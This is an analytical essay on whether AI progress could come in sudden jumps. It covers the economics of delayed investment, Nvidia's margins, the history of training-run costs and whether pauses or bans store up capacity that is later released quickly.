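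Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended using history. He argued that if sudden, important discoveries are rare in field after field, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows what it is, and one should expect it to apply to AI too. He suggested starting with a probability of about 5% and changing it only for a specific reason, such as learning that a bomb would use entirely new physics. He saw no such reason for AI, because he didn't think a human brain was a different kind of thing from a neural network. Bensinger thought this was like walking into a bookshop and worrying that it might not stock your book because most shops don't sell books. He considered the average technology the wrong comparison because human intelligence has already transformed the world once.

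Carl Shulman gave the gradualists' strongest reply. He argues that in technologies already explored, including computer science, progress has come from so many contributions that no single one dominates. He expects AI progress to accelerate enormously anyway, as AI systems help design their successors. In his view, it would take a "separate, additional miracle" for a secret algorithm, with no worse predecessors, to cause a huge jump at exactly the moment when that acceleration begins.

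Shulman's point counts heavily against anyone who expects both events independently. It counts less against Byrnes, because in his account the discovery causes the acceleration, so there is no coincidence to explain. The discovery would still have to be of a very rare kind. Bensinger accepted that someone with a detailed map of the route to AGI could reasonably dismiss a sudden breakthrough, but he rejected dismissing it merely because many clever people were competing. That seems right, because competition makes an idea less likely to stay hidden in a well-searched area but doesn't show how much people have searched.

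The mathematics release is new evidence on this last point. Thousands of mathematicians had studied the zeta function for over a century, and success would have brought great prestige. Yet according to Leech and colleagues, the model's paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts that a trick from his own work had turned up in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. Evidently, known techniques could have produced large results that a crowded, highly motivated field had missed.

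On the other hand, the zeta proof runs to 199 pages, which is closer to Christiano's picture of a lot of work than to one simple idea that changes everything. There are also far fewer mathematicians than people trying to improve AI, and they have far less money. If models can search for better training methods as easily as they search for proofs, developers may find some of the unknown slack in AI much sooner than people would have. A laboratory that ran such a search on a private model could then find many improvements within a few weeks, as OpenAI did with theorems, and its rivals would not know until it disclosed them or somebody leaked them.

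## What if only a few firms can use the slack?

Rivals may leave a well-known opportunity alone because only one or two firms have the chips, staff and data to take it. Those firms still want the profit, but nobody forces them to start early.

### One possible builder

Take again the AI system that is worth $1 billion to its builder, would cost $9 billion today and gets three times cheaper every year. With free entry, somebody builds it after two years and only breaks even. A firm without rivals can instead choose the date t that gives it the most profit in today's money, which means maximising

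e^(−rt) × (V − F(t))

where V is the system's value, F(t) is its cost at time t, and r is the yearly return the firm could earn on its money elsewhere. Waiting lowers the cost but postpones the profit. The two effects balance when

F = V × r / (r + c)

where c is the rate at which the cost falls, here ln 3, or about 1.1. If r is 10%, the firm waits until the cost is about $83 million, a twelfth of the value. That is some 2.3 years after rivals would have built the system. By then another month's delay would save about $7.6 million in costs and lose about the same amount in interest on the profit.

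The delay alone doesn't make progress jumpy. The weaker version of the system, worth $100 million, also arrives 2.3 years late, so outsiders would still see it a year before the full one.

A jump becomes likely when a rival appears. Suppose there is a version at every point on the pattern, so that the value of the best system grows tenfold a year. The lone firm is always selling what free entry would have produced 2.3 years earlier. If a second firm suddenly becomes able to build, both have a reason to use up the existing slack by going straight to the break-even point, where the best system is worth about 180 times as much. They would still need time and a great deal of money to get there.

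### What one or two rivals change

Even one rival shortens the wait considerably. If there is a chance h per year that a rival will build the system first and take the whole prize, the firm should act as though its discount rate were r + h instead of r. The table assumes that once the system breaks even, each rival has the same constant chance of building it and would take a year on average to do so.

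| Rivals | Wait after break-even | Cost when built | Value per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 months | $83 million | 12.0 |
| One | 8 months | $500 million | 2.0 |
| Two | 5 months | $657 million | 1.5 |
| Three | 3 months | $738 million | 1.4 |
| Ten | 1 month | $902 million | 1.1 |

The first rival shortens the delay by 19 months, and the next nine together shorten it by less than seven more. This is the best theoretical reason to think a handful of firms is enough.

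The rivals in the table don't react to one another. If two firms watch each other closely and the first to build takes everything, Fudenberg and Tirole's reasoning implies that one will build as soon as it can break even. But the two economists also found that both firms may adopt late when they gain little by being first, for instance because a rival can copy the product at once. Two firms are therefore enough to prevent a delay only if each believes that the other will move and that coming second is costly.

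### Why an established firm may wait longer

Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention replaces a product the monopolist already profits from. Economists call this the replacement effect. If the new AI system would replace an old product worth $600 million to the lone firm, the firm gains only $400 million by building the system. So it waits another ten months, until the cost is down to $33 million.

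The effect is weaker when a rival is likely to build the system anyway, because the established firm can then no longer protect its old product by waiting. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed that a monopolist may even have more reason than a newcomer to move first, since it would lose its monopoly by coming second. Arrow's point therefore matters most for an established firm that doesn't expect a serious challenge soon.

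### Google before ChatGPT

Google was probably in that position around 2020. Its researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017. In January 2020 they described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Human judges found 79% of its replies both sensible and specific, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best older chatbot tested. Google did not release Meena, even as a demonstration. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, and let small groups of the public try a restricted version in August 2022.

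Google had both reputational and commercial reasons to hold back. Chatbots invent facts and can be offensive, and Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, told staff in December 2022 that mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Search advertising brought in about $162 billion of parent company Alphabet's $283 billion revenue that year, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, estimated a few months later that an exchange with a language model cost about ten times as much as an ordinary search.

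OpenAI, which had no search engine to protect, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By one estimate, it had 100 million monthly users within two months. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March, sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's release, using a small version of LaMDA. It had not opened a chatbot to the public in the three years before ChatGPT. Google did have reason to worry about its reputation, since Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about astronomy.

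A newcomer moved first, as Arrow's reasoning suggests, but the replacement effect can't explain all of the restraint. Anthropic had finished an early version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 and also didn't release it, although it had no older product to protect. At least three companies could have released a good chatbot that summer, but none did for some months, so having several able firms wasn't enough to start a race until one of them acted.

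The episode still fits the gradualist account in one respect, because the slack did not build up for long. Even if LaMDA was good enough to sell when Google announced it, the delay before ChatGPT was only eighteen months, and it was probably shorter. Use of chatbots jumped much more than their abilities did, since OpenAI had been selling developers access to closely related models for months. ChatGPT's biggest effect was on what other companies believed about demand and about one another.

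### Nvidia's margin

Nvidia is a harder case for the gradualists, because its profit has been visible for years. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in September 2021, Christiano said that Nvidia sold its chips at a tenfold markup because its lead was that large. Yudkowsky asked how it could keep such a markup, which sounded to him like "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs".

Christiano answered that the lead had not been worth much, since Nvidia had historically sold few chips, especially for anything other than games. He thought Google had caught up very quickly with its own AI chips, called TPUs. He therefore expected competition to reduce the markup, making computing cheaper, and expected Nvidia to do worse than other companies that stood to gain from AI. He acknowledged that he had wrongly expected Google to fight harder for Nvidia's customers, and that he had lost the same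 bet with his own money over the previous year, when his shares in other semiconductor companies rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. The prediction had no deadline.

Five years later, the prediction has not come true. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was about 65% in mid-2021 and 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Its average price has gone from just under three times the cost of production to about four times. Christiano's tenfold markup would mean a margin of 90%, so his figure must have been too high or have applied only to some chips. Research spending doesn't explain the gap between price and production cost, because Nvidia kept $77.5 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue after all operating expenses.

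Rivals did enter, though slowly. 郑 (2026), in *没有黄仁勋的英伟达，还能守住芯片霸主地位吗？*, reports that Google has nearly a hundred outside customers for its TPUs, that AMD has begun shipping complete racks of AI chips to buyers including Meta and OpenAI, and that Microsoft has a new chip of its own. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that smaller rivals were winning over customers even before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November.

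How far Nvidia's lead has shrunk depends on the measure. The research firm Futurum, which 郑's article cites, gives it 95% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, a category that excludes TPUs. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia 65.5% of the computing power of all AI chips shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and Google most of the rest. 东方财富网's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026) reports a JPMorgan analyst's estimate that Nvidia has only 39% of the computing power that leading AI laboratories have contracted to buy, compared with 83% of AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025. But this comparison exaggerates the fall, because Nvidia charges more for its chips and its share of revenue would exceed its share of computing power even if nothing had changed.

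Nvidia's sales suggest where competition is working. Data-centre sales to the largest cloud companies, the buyers that can afford to design their own chips, grew by about 71% in a year, while those to everybody else almost tripled (calculated from growth rates in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Nvidia also expects its margin to slip to 71% or 72% in the next quarter, which could be the start of the erosion Christiano predicted or just the cost of introducing a new product. But it doesn't expect customers to leave soon, and it raised its forecast of revenue growth for the following financial year from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, 2026).

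### Does a lasting profit refute free entry?

Nvidia's profit counts against the simple premise that a large visible gain attracts enough competitors to remove it within a year or two. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had money, engineers and a strong motive, since they were paying the markup themselves, but they still needed years. A new chip takes a long time to design, and customers have to rewrite software they built on CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools. Koh (2026) explains in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* that this rewriting makes switching a nuisance even when a rival's chip is cheaper or faster. Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers also rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and orders of that size may leave less factory capacity for others.

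However, some of the profit probably comes from a shortage. When demand grows faster than factories can increase output, prices stay above cost even if there are several sellers. So competition can be working even if it hasn't yet brought prices down.

A high price also isn't the same as unused slack, because Nvidia sells its chips to anyone allowed to buy them and has a strong incentive to sell more. The markup does stop some buyers from getting computing they would have bought at cost. If it disappeared, the same money would buy about four times as much computing, which is only a little more than the growth in OpenAI's data-centre capacity during 2025. Factories couldn't supply that much at once, so even a sudden price war would probably release this slack over a year or more.

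Yudkowsky gave a related example in 2021. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips, had an advantage nobody shared, and Intel had held one before it, even though competitors were investing billions. The example is a good reason not to assume that leads disappear, but it is a poor argument for jumps, because chips improved remarkably steadily under both leaders. Likewise, the lone builder in the earlier example keeps a large profit and a store of slack while its products improve on a regular schedule.

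### How crowded is the frontier in 2026?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models at the end of 2026. Meta and xAI have enough computing power to challenge them, and several Chinese developers are some months behind. Very few others could join quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A new developer can rent computing power from these owners, but it needs their agreement as well as the money.

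The gap between the leading firms has narrowed as they have spent more. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google and Anthropic took most of a year to match it. Anthropic released a reasoning model within six months of OpenAI's first, o1. Since then, rivals have seldom needed more than a few months to catch up, though we can infer little from released models about the gaps between unreleased ones.

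At that distance, a few firms should be enough to use visible slack early. If each of two rivals would take four months on average to build the system in the example, the best wait after break-even is under two months. The estimate depends on each firm expecting the others to go ahead, and Google apparently didn't expect that in 2022. A leading developer would find it hard to make that mistake now, because customers compare the three companies' models whenever a new one appears. However, a small group can agree to slow down more easily than a large one.

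Having only a few firms is a bigger problem for the claim that progress will be smooth than for the claim that slack will be used early, because there are fewer independent projects to average out good and bad luck. Three companies can each run many small experiments but only a few of the largest training runs, so one lucky or failed run can noticeably change what the best available AI can do that year.

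## Do large upfront costs and uncertain returns hold slack back?

Very large training runs are rare partly because they cost so much and partly because nobody knows in advance how much a bigger model will earn. Either problem might stop a firm from using slack it can see. But a high cost stops the firm only if no cheaper version is worth building, and uncertainty stops it only if it can learn something by waiting and doesn't expect a rival to move first.

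### When a high cost is an obstacle

A high total cost delays a project when part of it is useless on its own. A town that can afford only half a bridge builds nothing until it can pay for the rest, because half a bridge carries no traffic. But a taxi company that can afford only half the cars it wants can buy those and start earning, even if the full fleet costs more than the bridge.

Developers can invest in language models gradually, since they can train a smaller model with a hundredth of the computing and sell access to it. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion before it opens, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, but the owner can open it one building at a time, and developers can rent space in it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreements with several data-centre owners, including one to use SpaceX's computers. Renting spreads the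 cost over time, though owners often want a commitment of several years before they build.

### What waiting is worth

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared the chance to invest in a project with a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy something later. A firm that invests today gives up the chance to learn more first, and if it can't get its money back, that chance may be worth more than the project's expected profit.

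Suppose a firm can build an AI system for $100 million. In a year, a customer will either pay $240 million for it or turn it down, with equal odds, and the interest rate is 10%. In millions of dollars, building today is worth

−100 + (½ × 240) / 1.1 = 9

If the firm waits for the customer's decision and can then build at once, it spends the money only if the answer is yes. Waiting is worth

½ × (240 − 100) / 1.1 = 64

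Most of the gain from waiting comes from learning the answer. If the firm still didn't know it at the end of the year, waiting would be worth only $18 million. If a rival built the system during the year and took the customer, waiting would be worth nothing.

The firm may have a third choice. For $5 million it could build a small version and find out today what the customer will decide. If the answer is yes, it builds the full system before a rival can. This pilot is worth

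−5 + ½ × (240 / 1.1 − 100) = 54

| Choice | Value if no rival appears | Value if a rival would build within the year |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | $9 million | $9 million |
| Wait a year | $64 million | Nothing |
| Run the pilot first | $54 million | $54 million |

Waiting is better than running the pilot only if the chance of losing to a rival is below 15%. Without a pilot, waiting is better than building now unless that chance is above 86%. Rivals alone may therefore do little to make a firm invest early in something very uncertain, and the argument for early use depends a good deal on cheap pilots.

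The example also favors waiting. If the system took a year to build, a firm that waited would get its money a year later. Even without rivals, waiting would then be worth about $54 million, no more than the pilot. A pilot that gave the right answer four times in five would still be worth $32 million.

### Scaling laws as pilots

AI developers have an unusually good way of running pilots. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published scaling laws for language models, which are formulas relating a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing used to train it. They found that a model's error in predicting text, L, falls steadily as the training computing, C, increases:

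L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing cuts the error by about 11%, and a hundred times as much by about 21%. Researchers can therefore train small models, fit a curve to their errors and forecast the error of a much larger one.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training run cost $40 million, so at the same rate the largest of these smaller models would have cost about $4,000 to train. OpenAI also forecast what share of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power, but said some other abilities remained hard to predict.

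A firm can learn little about income from a forecast of a model's error, so it also has to find out whether customers want the product. ChatGPT was a good pilot for testing demand. Epoch AI puts the computing cost of training GPT-3.5, the model behind it, at about $5 million, though OpenAI also had to pay its staff and run the service. Google also learned from ChatGPT's success how much demand there was.

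Pilots can be expensive in total. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about 10% going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for small-scale experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The final runs' share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. All three companies spent several times as much on exploration as on final runs, whereas the pilot in the example costs a twentieth as much as the project.

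But a developer can pay for exploration a little at a time and stop if the results are bad. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers want to be sure they have "algorithmically got the right thing" before they pay for a large run.

If developers that trail the leaders can avoid some of this expense by copying what worked, they should spend a larger share of their computing on final training runs. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and they think three companies are too few to draw a conclusion from.

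### Why did nobody spend a hundred times more in 2020?

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the researcher Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that companies could already afford a far larger model. He put GPT-3's computing cost at $5 million and guessed that staff had cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, which he rounded to $100 billion for all three. A model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 might cost $1 billion, or 1% of that total. Waymo, the driverless-car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product that Jones thought was much further from market.

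Jones expected GPT-3 to prompt projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months", but he listed some possible obstacles. He estimated that GPT-3 had needed chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so one project a hundred times larger would need about a full quarter's worth. Nobody knew how well hundreds of thousands of chips would work together. If many firms trained such models, competition might also remove the profit, because trained models have no equivalent of a drug patent. He doubted that competition would matter while there was still so much human work to replace.

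Scaling laws also gave a reason for caution. Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to stop holding at only about three times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3. A firm that went straight to a hundred times would have gone far beyond what it could forecast from the pilots. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern recalls that many people had expected GPT-3 to show diminishing returns, and that most, himself included, were surprised when it didn't.

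The hundredfold projects did not appear within months. Nine months later, Jones wrote that far less had happened than he had feared, and that persuading the people who controlled the budgets was much harder than he had thought.

The option value of waiting can explain some of this delay but probably not most of it, because a firm could have tried something five or ten times larger for a few tens of millions of dollars. Gwern's simpler explanation, in a reply to Jones's essay, was that the other leading laboratories didn't believe in scaling. He thought Google Brain was too focused on near-term products. DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, expected to reach AGI by reproducing the human brain's abilities one at a time. OpenAI couldn't match DeepMind's staff or funding, so it had more reason to try scaling.

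If Gwern was right, OpenAI had already run the pilot and published the results, and its rivals drew a different conclusion from them. This is a weakness in the argument for early use, because firms can all know about a method and still disagree about its value. But the disagreement didn't last. By April 2022, Google had trained the language model PaLM with about eight times the compute used for GPT-3.

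### What developers spent from 2020 to 2026

The table gives Epoch AI's cost estimate, in 2023 dollars, for the most expensive run on its list each year.

| Year | Model and developer | Cost of training run | Cost compared with GPT-3 | Computing compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI | $2 million | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and Nvidia | $4 million | 2 | 3 |
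| 2022 | GPT-3.5, OpenAI | $5 million | 2.5 | 8 |
| 2023 | GPT-4, OpenAI | $40 million | 20 | 68 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1, Meta | $50 million | 25 | 120 |
| 2025 | Grok 4, xAI | $500 million | 250 | 1,600 |

These figures leave out staff and failed experiments, and they count the cost of the machines only for the time each run used them. The list has no run from 2026, but Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and still puts the record cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4.

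Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, was the first model on the list to use a hundred times as much computing as GPT-3. That was almost three and a half years after Jones's essay. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was the first to cost a hundred times as much as GPT-3, whether we use Epoch AI's figure of $2 million for GPT-3 or Jones's $5 million.

Spending on data centres rose more evenly. Company accounts show that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $95 billion on buildings and equipment in 2020, $130 billion in 2021 and $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023. Figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) imply about $250 billion for 2024. The total was $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). In October 2026, the four companies expected to spend $720 billion to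 $740 billion that year. These totals include some spending that isn't for AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

The developers' computing bills grew faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

### Did the gap close in steps or at once?

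It closed in steps, some of them large. GPT-4 cost eight times as much as GPT-3.5, and Grok 4 cost ten times as much as Llama 3.1. The cost of the most expensive run grew about threefold a year on average between GPT-3 and Grok 4, so each of these two steps equaled about two years of average growth. The step to Grok 4 was less abrupt than it looks in the table, because xAI had released Grok-3 in February 2025. Epoch AI counts Grok-3 as the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at least 320 times as many as GPT-3.

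The move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was much more sudden. By Epoch AI's estimates, the cost of a run rose five hundredfold in fifteen months, from about $4,000 to $2 million. OpenAI could afford this because $2 million was still a small bill. It had spent twice that in 2019 on OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. The next hundredfold increase took five years because it needed far more chips, buildings and outside money. In this case, high costs made developers use slack more gradually, after they had used up the cheap slack in one jump.

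Yudkowsky raised a related objection to Christiano in 2021. He said that a slightly worse AI may well come first, but it may not produce the exciting result that persuades a company's board to spend $100 million scaling it up. ChatGPT's success was rather like that result, and companies changed their minds fairly suddenly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the AI computing power that chipmakers added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

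But even after a board changes its mind, the company can't use all the slack at once, because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. When every company tries to buy at the same time, some of the money goes to higher prices instead of more computing. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's planned spending to higher memory chip prices. Christiano predicted in 2021 that investment in AI would drive up input prices in this way.

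The gap has narrowed but not closed. In 2020 the four companies' capital spending was almost 50,000 times the cost of the largest training run. In 2026 it is about 1,500 times the cost of Grok 4. A run a hundred times as expensive as Grok 4 would cost $50 billion, as much as OpenAI's whole computing budget for the year. Several companies could afford a run ten times as expensive as Grok 4, but they may have better uses for the money. Transformer notes that xAI gave Grok 4 more initial training than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

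### How large a leap in spending would trouble Christiano?

Christiano conceded in 2021 that his view would be weaker if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in all of history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. Even well-funded projects could then suddenly afford many more improvements.

In Christiano's example, one year's spending is ten times everything spent before. If spending grows by a factor of g every year, each year's spending equals g − 1 times the total of all earlier years. Spending would therefore have to grow by a factor of 11 every year to reach that ratio.

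None of the main measures shows a year's spending close to ten times all earlier spending. The four companies' capital spending is growing about 1.8 times a year, which gives a ratio of 0.8. The actual ratio is lower because they spent a good deal before AI became important. Fitzgerald puts their lifetime total at over $2 trillion, so their spending in 2026 will be about half of everything they had spent before. Anthropic's computing bill grows about fourfold a year, which gives a ratio of three. These figures measure research spending imperfectly because they include the cost of serving customers, but research spending would have to be growing much faster than the rest to reach ten.

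A sudden, large increase in AI spending also gets harder as spending grows. World spending on AI data centres and equipment is already close to $1 trillion a year, and ten times that would be nearly a tenth of world output. Epoch AI thinks a sharp acceleration from here would require dramatic economic changes.

Spending on a particular method could still leap. A company with $50 billion of computing could move from a $5 million pilot to a $5 billion run by taking machines from other work, which might take weeks instead of years. The high cost of chips and buildings slowed the growth of training runs after GPT-3, but it can't slow a company that has already paid for them. Christiano allowed for something similar in 2021, when he said investment might speed up greatly near the end if self-improving AI turned out to be like Go, with only a few people working on it before a company like Google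 spent $10 billion within a few years.

A large leap of this kind could happen only if the method had been neglected until then. A company that runs many pilots should notice a good method while it is still weak, but it might miss one whose small versions look useless.

### What still has to be bought in one piece?

Developers can exploit most AI slack in small steps. They can buy a little more computing power for a finished model, add training environments one at a time, or test a change to a training method on a small model first. They don't have to commit to the whole of a large training run either, because engineers save the model regularly and can stop if its error isn't falling as expected from smaller pilot runs.

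Chip manufacturing is much harder to divide into small investments. A factory for the most advanced chips costs $20 billion or more and makes nothing until it is nearly complete. A company that designs a new chip must pay for years of engineering before it has anything to sell. Some power stations and long transmission lines have the same problem. A company may be able to put them off for years if investors become nervous, as they did in the autumn of 2026.

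Training runs that need more chips than any one site can hold may be another case. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, and Meta expects to have a site with 3.7 million by January 2028. A developer that wanted to use more in a single run would have to build a larger site or connect several, and a connection is useless until it is finished.

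Even so, each of these projects is usually small compared with the whole industry. A new chip factory, for example, adds only a modest share to the world's supply, and engineers usually need many months to bring it up to full production. The supply of computing can therefore grow fairly smoothly, even though companies have to build some parts of it in very large pieces.

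## Do pauses, bans and voluntary holds store up slack?

Even if the supply of computing grows smoothly, a law, an agreement or a company's own policy can stop developers from using it. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano made an exception for such restrictions. He thought a sudden takeoff "very likely" if something other than AI's own limits kept it out of AI research until people "one day" became willing to use it.

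The exception follows from how Christiano expects AI to take over research. At first people do nearly all the work and AI adds a little. AI's contribution grows faster than theirs, and when it catches up, the field is moving only about twice as fast as people would move it alone. Christiano couldn't see why AI would overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than when doubling still took a year.

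A ban could be the reason. Suppose AI could add an eighth as much progress as human researchers make today, and that its contribution doubles every year. If developers use it throughout, research goes at 1.5 times the human speed after two years, twice the human speed after three and five times after five. If a law keeps AI out of research for those five years, research stays at the human speed and then becomes five times as fast on the day the law ends. (In practice AI would improve more slowly under the ban, so the change would be smaller.)

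### What keeps growing during a hold

A hold usually stops one activity but leaves its inputs free to grow. If a law banned only the training of stronger models, chipmakers would still design better chips, and data-centre owners would still buy them for other work. Developers could save some of their earnings from existing models. Researchers could think up methods and test them on a small scale, and users would keep producing text that later models could learn from.

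If an input grows by a factor of g each year, a hold of T years stores at most

g^T

times the amount available when it began. The right value of g depends on what one counts. The computing used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4. The AI computing power that chipmakers add each quarter has lately grown about 2.5 times a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. If budgets stayed fixed and only chips improved, a developer might be able to buy 1.4 times as much computing each year.

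| Length of hold | At 4 times a year | At 2.5 times a year | At 1.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Six weeks | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| 90 days | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| One year | 4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Five years | About 1,000 | About 100 | About 5 |

These are upper bounds for computing, because they assume that computing grows as if there were no hold and that developers use all of it on the day the hold ends. Better methods could add to these figures, making the five-year ones 243 times as large if researchers also tripled training efficiency every year. That is unlikely, because researchers can't tell whether some methods work without trying them at full scale.

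Money would also limit the release. Even after five years of falling chip prices, a training run a thousand times as large as Grok 4's would cost more than $90 billion. Most of the thousandfold increase therefore comes from higher spending, and a developer that had gone five years without a better product to sell might struggle to raise the money.

A complete catch-up wouldn't count as a discontinuity on AI Impacts' measure, because five years of progress after a five-year wait is on trend. But people might have only a few months to adjust to changes that would otherwise have taken five years.

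### Who would buy the chips?

Jeffrey Heninger doubts that chips would improve as fast during a hold. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), he points out that AI is one of the main uses of graphics processors and the only use of Google's TPUs. If orders fell, chipmakers would have less money for research and less reason to build factories. AI data centres have since become Nvidia's main business, so a ban on all AI work would probably damage chip development more now than it would have in 2023.

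A hold on research alone would do less. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's computing that goes into making its models more capable. In its illustrative accounts, a company starts with 64% of its computing in such research and 19% in serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The company would keep buying chips because it could sell the extra computing to customers.

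The slack would then be easy to release. If the cap ended, the company in the example could raise the share of its computing used for research from 15% back to 64%, more than a fourfold increase, by moving machines from customers to research over a few weeks. A mild hold could store more computing than a strict one of the same length, because chip makers would stay in business.

### Do technologies catch up after a pause?

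Heninger searched for technologies that progressed faster after a pause than before it because an important input had kept improving in the meantime, and he reported finding none. The pause had to interrupt a clear trend and have an external cause, such as a war or a law. He looked through several hundred graphs from the 21 case studies in AI Impacts' investigation of discontinuities and the 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, which mostly tracks costs and production. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

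The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds rose very quickly for two years, then progress stopped again just short of the old trend. Heninger adds that few people put money into such cars. If the record had been worth more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner, as the market argument would predict.

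Optical cable capacity fits the expected shape better, since it paused and then rapidly returned to trend. But the pause had a technical cause, as the fourth generation of cables needed three changes that worked only in combination.

America's ban on alcohol, from 1920 to 1933, is a cleaner case of a prohibition that ended. Industry in general became more efficient during those years, and other countries kept making alcohol. Heninger couldn't find comparable figures for the cost of alcohol before and after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

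He also considers nuclear power. New American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. If the progress expected from the old trend had been stored up as slack, removing the rules now would make reactors about a million times cheaper, but even enthusiasts hope only for a factor of ten. This is a weak test, because steel and concrete alone cost too much for reactors to become anything like a million times cheaper.

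Heninger suspects catch-up is rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed a year later under strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. A ban also drives away investors and students, and the students are harder to win back. He concludes that AI progress would most likely resume at its old speed or more slowly, though he still considers a rapid catch-up plausible.

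Several readers thought Heninger had dismissed his own examples. One proposed another, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers almost stopped building battleships. Aircraft improved in the meantime. The United States entered the Second World War with eight aircraft carriers and built more than a hundred during it, though a country at war would have built many ships anyway. Heninger looked up the total tonnage of each navy and found a possible catch-up for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A specialist then persuaded him that the figures were too unreliable to use.

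A better objection is that important technologies have hardly ever stopped and then restarted freely, so there are few cases in which catch-up could have appeared. Heninger's study is stronger evidence that bans don't end cleanly than that progress stays slow after a ban does end cleanly. It is also weak evidence about a company that delays a training run by six weeks, because the company still has its staff, investors and chips when it resumes.

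### Should safety researchers leave slack unused?

In training from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards safer AI. The method also made chatbots easier to sell, and some people who worry about AI thought he had helped to speed up something dangerous.

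Christiano replied in early 2023 that avoiding the method would have made people underestimate AI for longer, "leading to faster and more abrupt change later as people realize they've been wrong" (quoted in Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, 2023). He also expected that holding down spending now would make it grow faster later. He thought most useful safety work would happen once AI systems were close to being dangerous, so he was willing to give up some time beforehand to have more time then.

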